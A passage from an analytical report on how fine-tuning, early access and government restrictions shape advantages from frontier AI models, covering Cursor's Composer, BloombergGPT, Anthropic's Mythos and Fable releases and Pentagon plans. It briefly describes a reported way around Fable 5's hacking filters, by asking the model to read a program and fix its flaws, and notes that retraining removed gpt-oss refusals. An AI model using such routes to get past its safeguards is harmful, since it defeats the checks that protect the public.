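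These results come from laboratory experiments, which are better evidence than exam scores. OpenAI points out that computer tests of protein models often fail to predict whether the models will be useful. But the company compared the results with natural proteins and older laboratory methods, and gave no results on the same task for the unmodified small GPT-4o or for other specialised protein models. The 50-fold figure therefore measures the whole project, including Retro's screening platform and its scientists' judgement, and it is unknown how much the extra training contributed. The figure also refers to markers in cells in a dish, which is still far from showing that a treatment works.

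The case is a strong example of exclusive access. GPT-4b micro was never broadly available, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro, though the company says its research team formed the collaboration. Retro had the main finding in early 2025, and the public learned the details in August. OpenAI has since turned this kind of specialisation into a product line. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-Rosalind, the first of a series designed to reason better in fields such as biochemistry and genomics.

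### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor comes closest to a fair measurement, because it published scores for both Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5. For the two public tests, it also gave the scores that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had reported.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's private test) | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
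| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes in public software) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi is smaller on tests further from Cursor's own business. It is 25 points on CursorBench, 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, and between almost nothing and 9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on whose score for Kimi is used. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the two models' performance on SWE-bench Multilingual as similar.

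Cursor has a reasonable explanation. Public tests consist mostly of fully described problems whose solutions may have leaked into training data, while CursorBench comes from its engineers' actual work. The typical request is short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two common public tests. A model that has practised on such work should improve most on CursorBench. But Cursor also trained Composer in the same software and with the same tools that it used for the test, and Kimi had no such practice. Some of the 25 points probably come from familiarity with Cursor's tools, which is useful to Cursor because it sells them but has little value for anyone else.

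In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which used the same Kimi base model as Composer 2 but much more reinforcement learning. This time there were independent scores. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) put it at 62 on an index of programming ability, up from 48 for Composer 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at high-effort settings. The index averaged three tests, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them, a set of hard software problems on which Composer's score rose from 12% to 47%. It gained two and three points on the other two. Since the base model was the same, it cannot explain the improvement, though changes to Cursor's surrounding software might account for a little of it.

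Composer 2.5 still had an advantage on Cursor's own benchmark. According to launch figures in handyai's *Model Drop*, it beat GPT-5.5's default setting by four points on CursorBench but lost to GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench.

Cursor started from a model that anyone could download. After reports had identified the base model, Moonshot stated that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2, under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Composer 2.5 is available only inside Cursor's products. There was therefore no model gap between Cursor and another firm that downloaded Kimi, and the whole difference between them was an adaptation gap.

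### Specialised models that general ones matched or beat

BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023, is the standard cautionary example. Bloomberg trained all 50 billion weights from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text, rather than fine-tuning an existing model. But like companies that fine-tune, it expected its specialist data to give it a better model for its own field. The paper *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model did well against three general models, chosen partly because Bloomberg could get access to them.

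The comparison left out GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested the July 2023 version of GPT-4 on public financial tasks and compared its scores with those Bloomberg had published. It also included much smaller models that other researchers had trained for a single task each.

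| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about financial reports in conversation | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Judging sentiment in news and short posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT by the widest margin on questions that required arithmetic and several steps of reasoning. BloombergGPT kept a small lead only in picking out names. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain its success. Nobody outside Bloomberg could repeat the comparison on the company's twelve internal tasks, where BloombergGPT may have done better because it was trained on Bloomberg's documents.

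The last column shows that a small, cheap specialist model beat GPT-4 by a wide margin in two of the four rows. The winner at finding names was a simple statistical model trained on similar financial agreements. The same kind of model scored 17.2 when trained on general text. For a narrow task with many labelled examples, the right data can matter far more than the size of the model.

The evidence is more systematic in medicine, where several groups had continued the pretraining of open-weight models on biomedical text and reported improvements. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven of these medical language models with their own base models, using the best instructions for each model. The medical version was better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and statistically tied in the rest. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical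 Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), covered ten models and added questions about doctors' clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models were better in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%.

Choosing instructions separately for each model is important because if researchers refine the wording for their own model and then reuse it for the base model, some of the gain they report comes from the wording. Prompting can also make up for a lack of fine-tuning. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) describes how researchers used an ordinary GPT-4 and a careful combination of prompts to match or beat Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine. They needed no access to GPT-4's weights.

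### Where the gains are largest

The medical models learned from publicly available text, much of which was probably already in their base models' training data. Cursor had records of real programming sessions, and Retro had a laboratory that could test new proteins, resources that the base model's developer lacked. Both companies could also check whether an answer was right, Cursor by running tests on a program, which takes minutes, and Retro by seeing whether a cell showed the markers.

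Fine-tuning can achieve little even when success is easy to score. In the gpt-oss study, the model either found the hidden text in each hacking puzzle or failed to, yet training on the puzzles achieved little. There were only 264 of them, mostly from public competitions, and they exercised skills on which OpenAI had already spent heavily. Cursor had a steady supply of new, harder tasks, but it also spent far more money, so we can't tell from these cases how much of the difference came from better data and how much from a larger budget.

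This suggests that the insurer with thirty years of investigated claims could gain from training a model on them. It should expect much less from training on published insurance law, which is already in a general model's training data.

### Estimates of gains after pretraining

The first serious attempt to put a general number on all this was Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements on very different tests, so they converted each one into the extra computing that would have produced it. If a model trained with an amount of computing C performs, after an enhancement, as well as an unenhanced model trained with C′, then

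compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the model's score on that test as much as five times the training computing would have. In one example, a model with 6.7 billion weights was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and then beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the small model's original training.

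Most of the enhancements they reviewed were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. The fine-tuning usually cost under 1% of the original training. These numbers come from existing papers, not new experiments, and most apply only to a narrow set of tests. For example, one training method had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests.

Many of the enhancements also involved no fine-tuning. Showing a model a few solved examples in the prompt was worth more than a factor of 26 on one set of tests, and anyone with a chat window can do that. So the review supports the claim that a finished model can become much better, but only partly supports the claim that someone with the weights has a large advantage over someone without them.

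The largest change since then has been reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that this improved results on difficult science and mathematics tests as much as using about 10 times more computing would, though the figure could be anywhere from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from letting the model think for longer when it answered. Models barely improved on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch examined, including guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction, which is hard to score as right or wrong.

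The 2023 finding that fine-tuning costs less than 1% as much as pretraining looks out of date. Cursor used several times as much computing on its Composer models as had gone into their base model. Large gains are still possible after pretraining, but the largest may no longer be cheap, which would favour rich owners more than the 2023 figures implied. Nobody has replaced those figures with reliable new ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that developers publish too little about the computing they use after pretraining for outsiders to work out a trend. It also argues that much of the progress usually credited to better algorithms came from better data.

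*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning for chess models of 20 million to 680 million weights, then tested them on chess puzzles. Reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on the first try. When a model could make 16 attempts, the benefit was smaller, and more pretraining was often a better use of computing power. Cursor found improvement on both measures in its much larger model, so the pattern is not universal. Where it holds, a rival with a better base model could catch up with an expensively tuned model by making many attempts at each problem.

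### How long an edge lasts

The compute-equivalent gain allows a rough calculation. Suppose fine-tuning is worth a factor G, and that general progress in methods and data makes computing g times as productive every year. General models catch up after about

T = log G / log g years

Epoch AI's best guess for g is 10, with a range of 2 to 50. If g is 10, an edge worth a factor of 5 lasts about eight months, and one worth a factor of 20 lasts about sixteen months. If g is 2, the smaller edge lasts more than two years and the larger more than four years. If g is 50, they last about five months and nine months. Developers also keep buying more chips, which shortens all these times. But g is an average over many abilities, and a general model won't learn an insurer's private claims history no matter how much time passes. The part of the edge that comes from better reasoning should therefore fade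 much faster than the part that comes from knowing things nobody else has recorded.

Moonshot's Kimi models have improved quickly. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2 in March, and Moonshot released K2.6, which has the same basic architecture as K2.5, on 20 April. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that, in an independent measurement by Artificial Analysis, K2.6 gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance on 39% of the general knowledge questions it could not answer correctly, down from 65% for K2.5. Anyone who had paid to train that fault out of K2.5 could have got much of the improvement for free by waiting three months.

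Cursor replaced Composer 2 after two months, reusing the base model and much of the method. An owner who does this loses the value of the old weights fairly quickly, but keeps the data, the graders and the experience, and can apply them to the next base model. By July, Cursor's partner SpaceXAI had launched Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model the two companies trained together. They are also training a larger model from scratch, which is to use ten times the total computing of Composer 2.5. Although Cursor is one of the most successful fine-tuners of somebody else's model, it evidently saw good reasons to have a base model of its own.

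Changes to the tests make it harder to track a model's advantage over time. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index on which Composer 2.5 scored 62. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists version 2.1, with a new software engineering test and a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, so the scores from May cannot be compared with current ones.

### From a better score to an advantage

A higher benchmark score does not necessarily earn a model's owner more money. Composer 2.5's main commercial attraction was its price. Artificial Analysis calculated that a task cost 7 cents at the standard setting, compared with $4.10 and $4.82 for the two models that scored three or four points higher. Some of that difference is due to Kimi, which was already cheap to run before Cursor fine-tuned it. These are also the prices that customers pay, and outsiders cannot tell how much profit Cursor makes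 at 7 cents. Still, Cursor benefits from no longer having to buy every answer from a competitor, and benchmarks do not measure that benefit.

A strategic advantage also requires that rivals cannot buy, copy or do without what the owner has. Composer clearly does not meet this condition, because any programmer could subscribe to it and two general models were slightly better. GPT-4b micro comes closer, since outsiders could not use it. An advantage can also outlast the model that produced it. If a better protein model appears next year, Retro will still have its redesigned proteins and what it learned by testing them. A company that used a temporary lead to win long contracts, or an army that used one to map an opponent's networks, would also keep what it gained, so a lead of eight months might be enough.

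The published cases are a poor sample of all attempts. Companies announce the models that worked, while a bank that spent a year building a model no better than one it could rent has little reason to tell anyone. Even in medicine, most of the published gains disappeared when researchers properly compared the models with their base models. OpenAI did publish a near-failure, the hacking half of the gpt-oss study, but that result helped it justify a release. This suggests that the typical gain is smaller than the reported ones. But the most valuable successes may also be missing, because a trading firm or intelligence service whose model outperformed everyone else's would have even less reason to publish.

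## Who can use or fine-tune the strongest models today?

A firm that wants to repeat Cursor's success needs a strong model it is free to retrain, and in late 2026 very few of the strongest models qualify. Almost anyone can pay to use GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations can use versions with fewer safeguards, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights. The models that outsiders can retrain are mostly older, smaller or some months behind the strongest ones.

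### Fine-tuning for sale

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep working only while OpenAI runs the base models they are built on. The company plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a customer who fine-tunes it on the last permitted day will have about eight days to use the result.

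OpenAI's fine-tuning service never covered its best recent models. In the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers complained that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. Those models date from April 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a private trial of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but its public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as open to tuning.

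In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) quotes the company's email explaining the decision. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers need fine-tuning. This is plausible for format and tone, but less convincing for a customer like the insurer with its private claims files. Falling demand is also weak evidence when the only models available for fine-tuning are a year old, because ordinary customers could not test whether a tuned GPT-5.5 would beat an untuned one.

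Some developers said prompting could not replace their fine-tuned models. One developer in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters and found that instructions and retrieved documents did not keep a personality consistent. Others worried about the money they had spent on models that would soon stop working. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money and said the change hurt the main appeal of its services. We can't tell from these few complaints how many customers lost something they could not replace.

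Sawers also reports a different view from Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks a few companies, such as Cursor, are training models more than ever, with their own research teams and chips, while everyone else leaves the model alone and improves the prompts, tools and tests around it. If Voss is right, the adaptation gap is growing partly because most firms have decided that fine-tuning isn't worth the trouble.

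Sawers also recalls that Jeremy Howard said in a podcast, three months after his essay on unequal access, that he still did not know how to fine-tune language models properly. Howard recommended continued pretraining instead. Sawers presents OpenAI's decision as following that advice, but OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service without opening one for continued pretraining.

Amazon sells continued pretraining through a service that its cloud business, AWS, launched in December 2025 for retraining its Nova models. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from Amazon's unfinished checkpoints, which developers seldom share, and can mix their own data with Amazon's so that the model forgets less of what it has already learned. They can also connect their own reward functions for reinforcement fine-tuning.

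Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025), about 190 times the computing cost in the earlier billion-token example. A bank could afford the fee far more easily than a small hospital could. The first customers included Sony, Reddit and Booking.com.

Some companies report large gains from fine-tuning. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries told AWS that its version of Nova 2 Lite, trained on its private code, beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code and by 20 on a test of function calls. But this is a testimonial on a sales page, and it compares the tuned model with another company's model rather than with an untuned Nova 2 Lite. The result may also be weak evidence about frontier models, since Nova 2 Lite is the smallest of its family and Sonnet 4.5 was a mid-sized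 model from 2025.

AWS also lets customers fine-tune its Ergo model and open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, either with adapters or by changing every weight. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models. Mistral Forge competes with Nova Forge, and Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service rents out computing for training open-weight models. A firm that can accept a model a few months behind the best therefore has several services to choose from for training it.

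Sawers notes that Google and Anthropic still offered some fine-tuning to business customers in May, Google through its own cloud and Anthropic through Amazon's. Google has offered supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship for much of 2025, while the Claude model that Amazon opened to fine-tuning in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its family.

| Model | Who can use it in December 2026 | Who can retrain it |
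|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 series | Paying customers | OpenAI and any partner with private rights |
| GPT-4.1 | Paying customers, until 14 January 2027 | Active fine-tuning customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Amazon Nova 2 | AWS customers | Nova Forge subscribers, on Amazon's computers |
| Qwen, Gemma and other open-weight models | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence | The same people |

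Generally, the stronger a model is, the less its developer lets outsiders change it. One reason is safety, since retraining can remove a model's refusals, as it did with gpt-oss. Another is commercial, as Cursor shows: it sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and now competes with both companies using a model it tuned itself.

### Private arrangements and the GPT-3 licence

Large customers have sometimes obtained more than the public price list offers. In 2024 OpenAI described a model it had built with Harvey, a legal software company, by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law. Retro's protein model came from a similar partnership. In its current notices, OpenAI mentions only that some developers may be able to pay for "dedicated capacity" to keep using a retired model, which does not let them retrain it.

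In September 2020, Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time. Other customers could still send prompts through OpenAI's programming interface, but Microsoft could modify the underlying model and use it in its own products. The licence gave a very large company rights over a leading model that its competitors could not buy, with no government or licensing rule involved.

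The original advantage did not last long. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to fine-tuning by ordinary customers in December 2021, about fifteen months after the licence, and in 2022 Meta and the research project BigScience each released weights for a model of about the same size. Microsoft had meanwhile started to build GPT-3 into its products, and it had a relationship with OpenAI that it could renew. The right to the next model was probably worth more than the right to GPT-3. When the two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025, they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032.

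### Mythos Preview and its first users

The best-known restrictions of 2026 concerned who could use a model and when, and none gave a customer rights like Microsoft's. The first came on 7 April, when Anthropic gave 11 large technology companies and other organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners could use the model through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of this use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

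As evidence for the security case, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted the owners of important software to find flaws in it before attackers did. It planned to offer such abilities widely only after it had safeguards to block their most dangerous uses.

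A small group in a private online forum got unauthorised access to Mythos on launch day, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. Officials feared misuse, and also that Anthropic had too few chips to serve the newcomers without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects American government networks, was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names the presidential adviser David Sacks among those who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

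Fear of misuse is a reason to choose users carefully. The other objection, fear of a queue, gives a powerful customer a reason to keep others out, which is close to the worry about exclusive access. Still, the reports relied on unnamed officials and the objection did not last long, so The Next Web went too far in writing that the government had "apparently sought to monopolise" the model's abilities. On 2 June, after discussions that included the government, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, twice as many as it had reportedly planned. 9to5Mac (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

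Anthropic chose partners whose software is so widely used that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to allocate a few places, though it favours organisations that are already large. Anthropic, which then had about 200 partners, also estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced hacking abilities and tools to defend themselves.

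### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order that could give the government access to new frontier models before anyone else outside the companies that develop them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. Everyone else would get access only after that.

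Trump's order expressly ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an act of Congress authorising it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another power, export control, to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable just days before, with filters that kept the public from using its strongest hacking capabilities. In response to the order, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately.

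According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's filters, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. If this had exposed the full abilities of Mythos to hundreds of millions of users, an urgent order would have made sense. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a clear process set out in law.

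Anthropic had an interest in this argument, but outside experts made it too. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether it knew of anything worse.

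The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called export-control law "a strained fit". The law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a model's future answers do not exist until someone asks for them. The Commerce Department's export bureau had also said that the mere possibility of access does not count as an export. Rules drafted under President Biden would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded them in May 2025.

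On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. Officials could check a hundred known organisations much more easily than the whole public, which may explain why the version with fewer safeguards returned first. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

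Anthropic made concessions to get this result. It agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases, according to a letter from the commerce secretary that 9to5Mac quotes. It also added safeguards against the weakness, which researchers at Amazon had found. *Fable's return and fallout* reported that some users complained within days that the model had become worse. So the public got Fable back quickly, but perhaps in a more restricted form.

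### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI was the next company to restrict a model. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol generally on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model and two cheaper versions only to a small group of partners. AsiaOne put the number at about 20, and OpenAI had not named any of them. The approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

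OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) contains arguments for and against restricting access. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged it better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks from start to finish. Still, the company acknowledged that tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, which is a fair reason to start with a limited release. It objected to making government-approved access the norm, because this kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

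The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. It is unclear whether OpenAI really had a choice. It described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had just seen the government force its main rival's models offline. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, made the same argument in more detail. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight.

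In July the government's role seemed to grow. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval, through a scheme called Gold Eagle, for the lists of partners in their security programmes. The White House insisted that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's two unnamed sources were right, the government had taken over the choice of early users from the companies, which still controlled retraining of the models.

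The administration finished its framework in early August, showed it to selected companies and declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting access would slightly shorten the employees' head start, but the government's users would gain a head start too.

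Companies the White House had not invited did not know the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were, and that smaller labs were unhappy. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. Firms were still competing for membership, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

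Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said that the framework would change as the technology developed. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because a hacker could exploit the test questions, but it is hard to see how one could exploit a published rule for choosing hospitals and banks.

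As an example of possible abuse, the Center for American Progress describes an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. The Center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But a secret list makes such a decision hard to discover, and early use of a very strong model, even without retraining, might help a campaign in its last weeks.

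On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers of access, which gave security teams a more regular way to apply and took in the existing Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as of December vetted security teams and life scientists can use the model for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. OpenAI's list of retired models also suggests that customers have different levels of access, because its recommended replacement for one hacking model is the most capable one "available to you".

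### What the chosen users gained

The best evidence that early access helped comes from the first Mythos partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by June, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic did not measure how many they would have found without Mythos, and an excluded company might have found many of the same flaws with the best public model. A fair test would compare partners with similar firms outside the programme, ideally by counting later break-ins rather than flaws.

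Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them, so a partner with a small security team may have ended up mainly with a long list of unrepaired flaws. Outsiders also benefited when the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg repaired the flaws that Mythos had found, since everyone who installed the updates was safer, but a bank that used the model to repair its private systems kept that benefit to itself.

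In Anthropic's December tests, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with their different safeguards in place, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on one set of scientific research tasks. Someone without special access therefore gives up little on work that the filters leave alone. Special access matters for the work they block, mainly hacking and some biology. Even in those areas, particular models do not stay ahead for long. Claude Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards, scored 67.6% on a hacking test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations.

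How much the excluded firms and countries lost is mostly a matter of argument. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese developers win foreign customers. Outside the United States, the June order made dependence on American models look risky, because a decision in Washington had cut off users everywhere within hours. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the episode as a question of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and develop AI without relying on foreign suppliers. But most users probably lost little, since only one model was unavailable for 19 days and they could still use its predecessors.

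Access to the strongest hacking abilities has been limited to vetted users for much longer. This began in April and continues in December, with newer models replacing older ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, so the first partners' head start may have been eight to 14 months. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, or for an intelligence agency to find flaws in other countries' systems and keep them secret.

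## How do governments adapt models for their own use?

Early access gives a government the same model that other customers get later, but many governments also want a version that nobody else has. Some ask a developer to alter a closed model for them, while others download open weights and train the model themselves. Many contracts and announcements describe both approaches, but there are almost no published measurements of what an adapted model did for an army or an intelligence service.

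### What a state can add

The most obvious thing a government can add to a model is data. A company can buy records or collect them from customers, but a government can also tap telephones, photograph foreign bases from orbit and read other governments' messages. An intelligence service may also have decades of old assessments, which, somewhat like an insurer's claims files, can be checked against what happened later. But wars and coups are much rarer than insurance claims, so the archive contains a vast amount of text for a model to imitate but relatively few outcomes for scoring its predictions. The agencies that own the text may also refuse to combine it.

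States also have legal power over developers and their staff. The Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use the act to make the company supply its model without restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, so it is still unclear whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Countries with conscription can call up engineers as reservists, as Israel did.

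A company cannot lawfully train a model on a state's secrets without that state's permission, however much computing power it has. Armies and intelligence agencies already have buildings approved for secret work and networks with no connection to the internet, though they often depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the computing. They may also want to use models for things that a developer's standard terms forbid, such as hacking or surveillance. A government can negotiate an exemption from those terms or, if it has its own copy of the weights, ignore them.

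### The plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March, citing an unnamed defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Claude were already answering questions in classified settings, including about targets in Iran, but they could only read the classified material and had not been trained on it. The official expected training to make models more accurate at certain tasks, but the report included no measurements to support this.

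The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to bring together a copy of a company's model and the classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. These terms leave open who would own the trained weights, which may be worth more to both sides than the data.

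The Pentagon planned to test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before using any classified data. This is a sensible first step because outsiders could check the results. But a good result would be little evidence of how well models would handle intercepted conversations or agents' reports. The base model might also have already learned from similar images, which could be the only reason for a poor result.

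The main risk is that a model trained on classified documents could reveal secrets to government staff who are not cleared to see them. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, explained in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* that this could happen if staff across the department shared one model. When a model only reads documents, the software can check a user's clearance before fetching each one, but training stores some of their contents in the model's weights, where no such check exists.

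One solution would be to train a separate adapter for each level of clearance. Each would add only about 9 gigabytes of storage in the earlier trillion-weight example. But each adapter would learn from less data, and the plan would lose much of its appeal, which comes from combining sources. Mehta was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because only the military would have these versions. But someone could steal the weights, and a foreign intelligence service with a copy could question the model for months without anyone noticing.

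There is still no public confirmation that any company has trained a model on the Pentagon's classified data, or even that the unclassified trial took place. The department has since announced new suppliers and products, but these announcements are about using models, and using a model on a classified network does not require training it there.

### Government versions of commercial models

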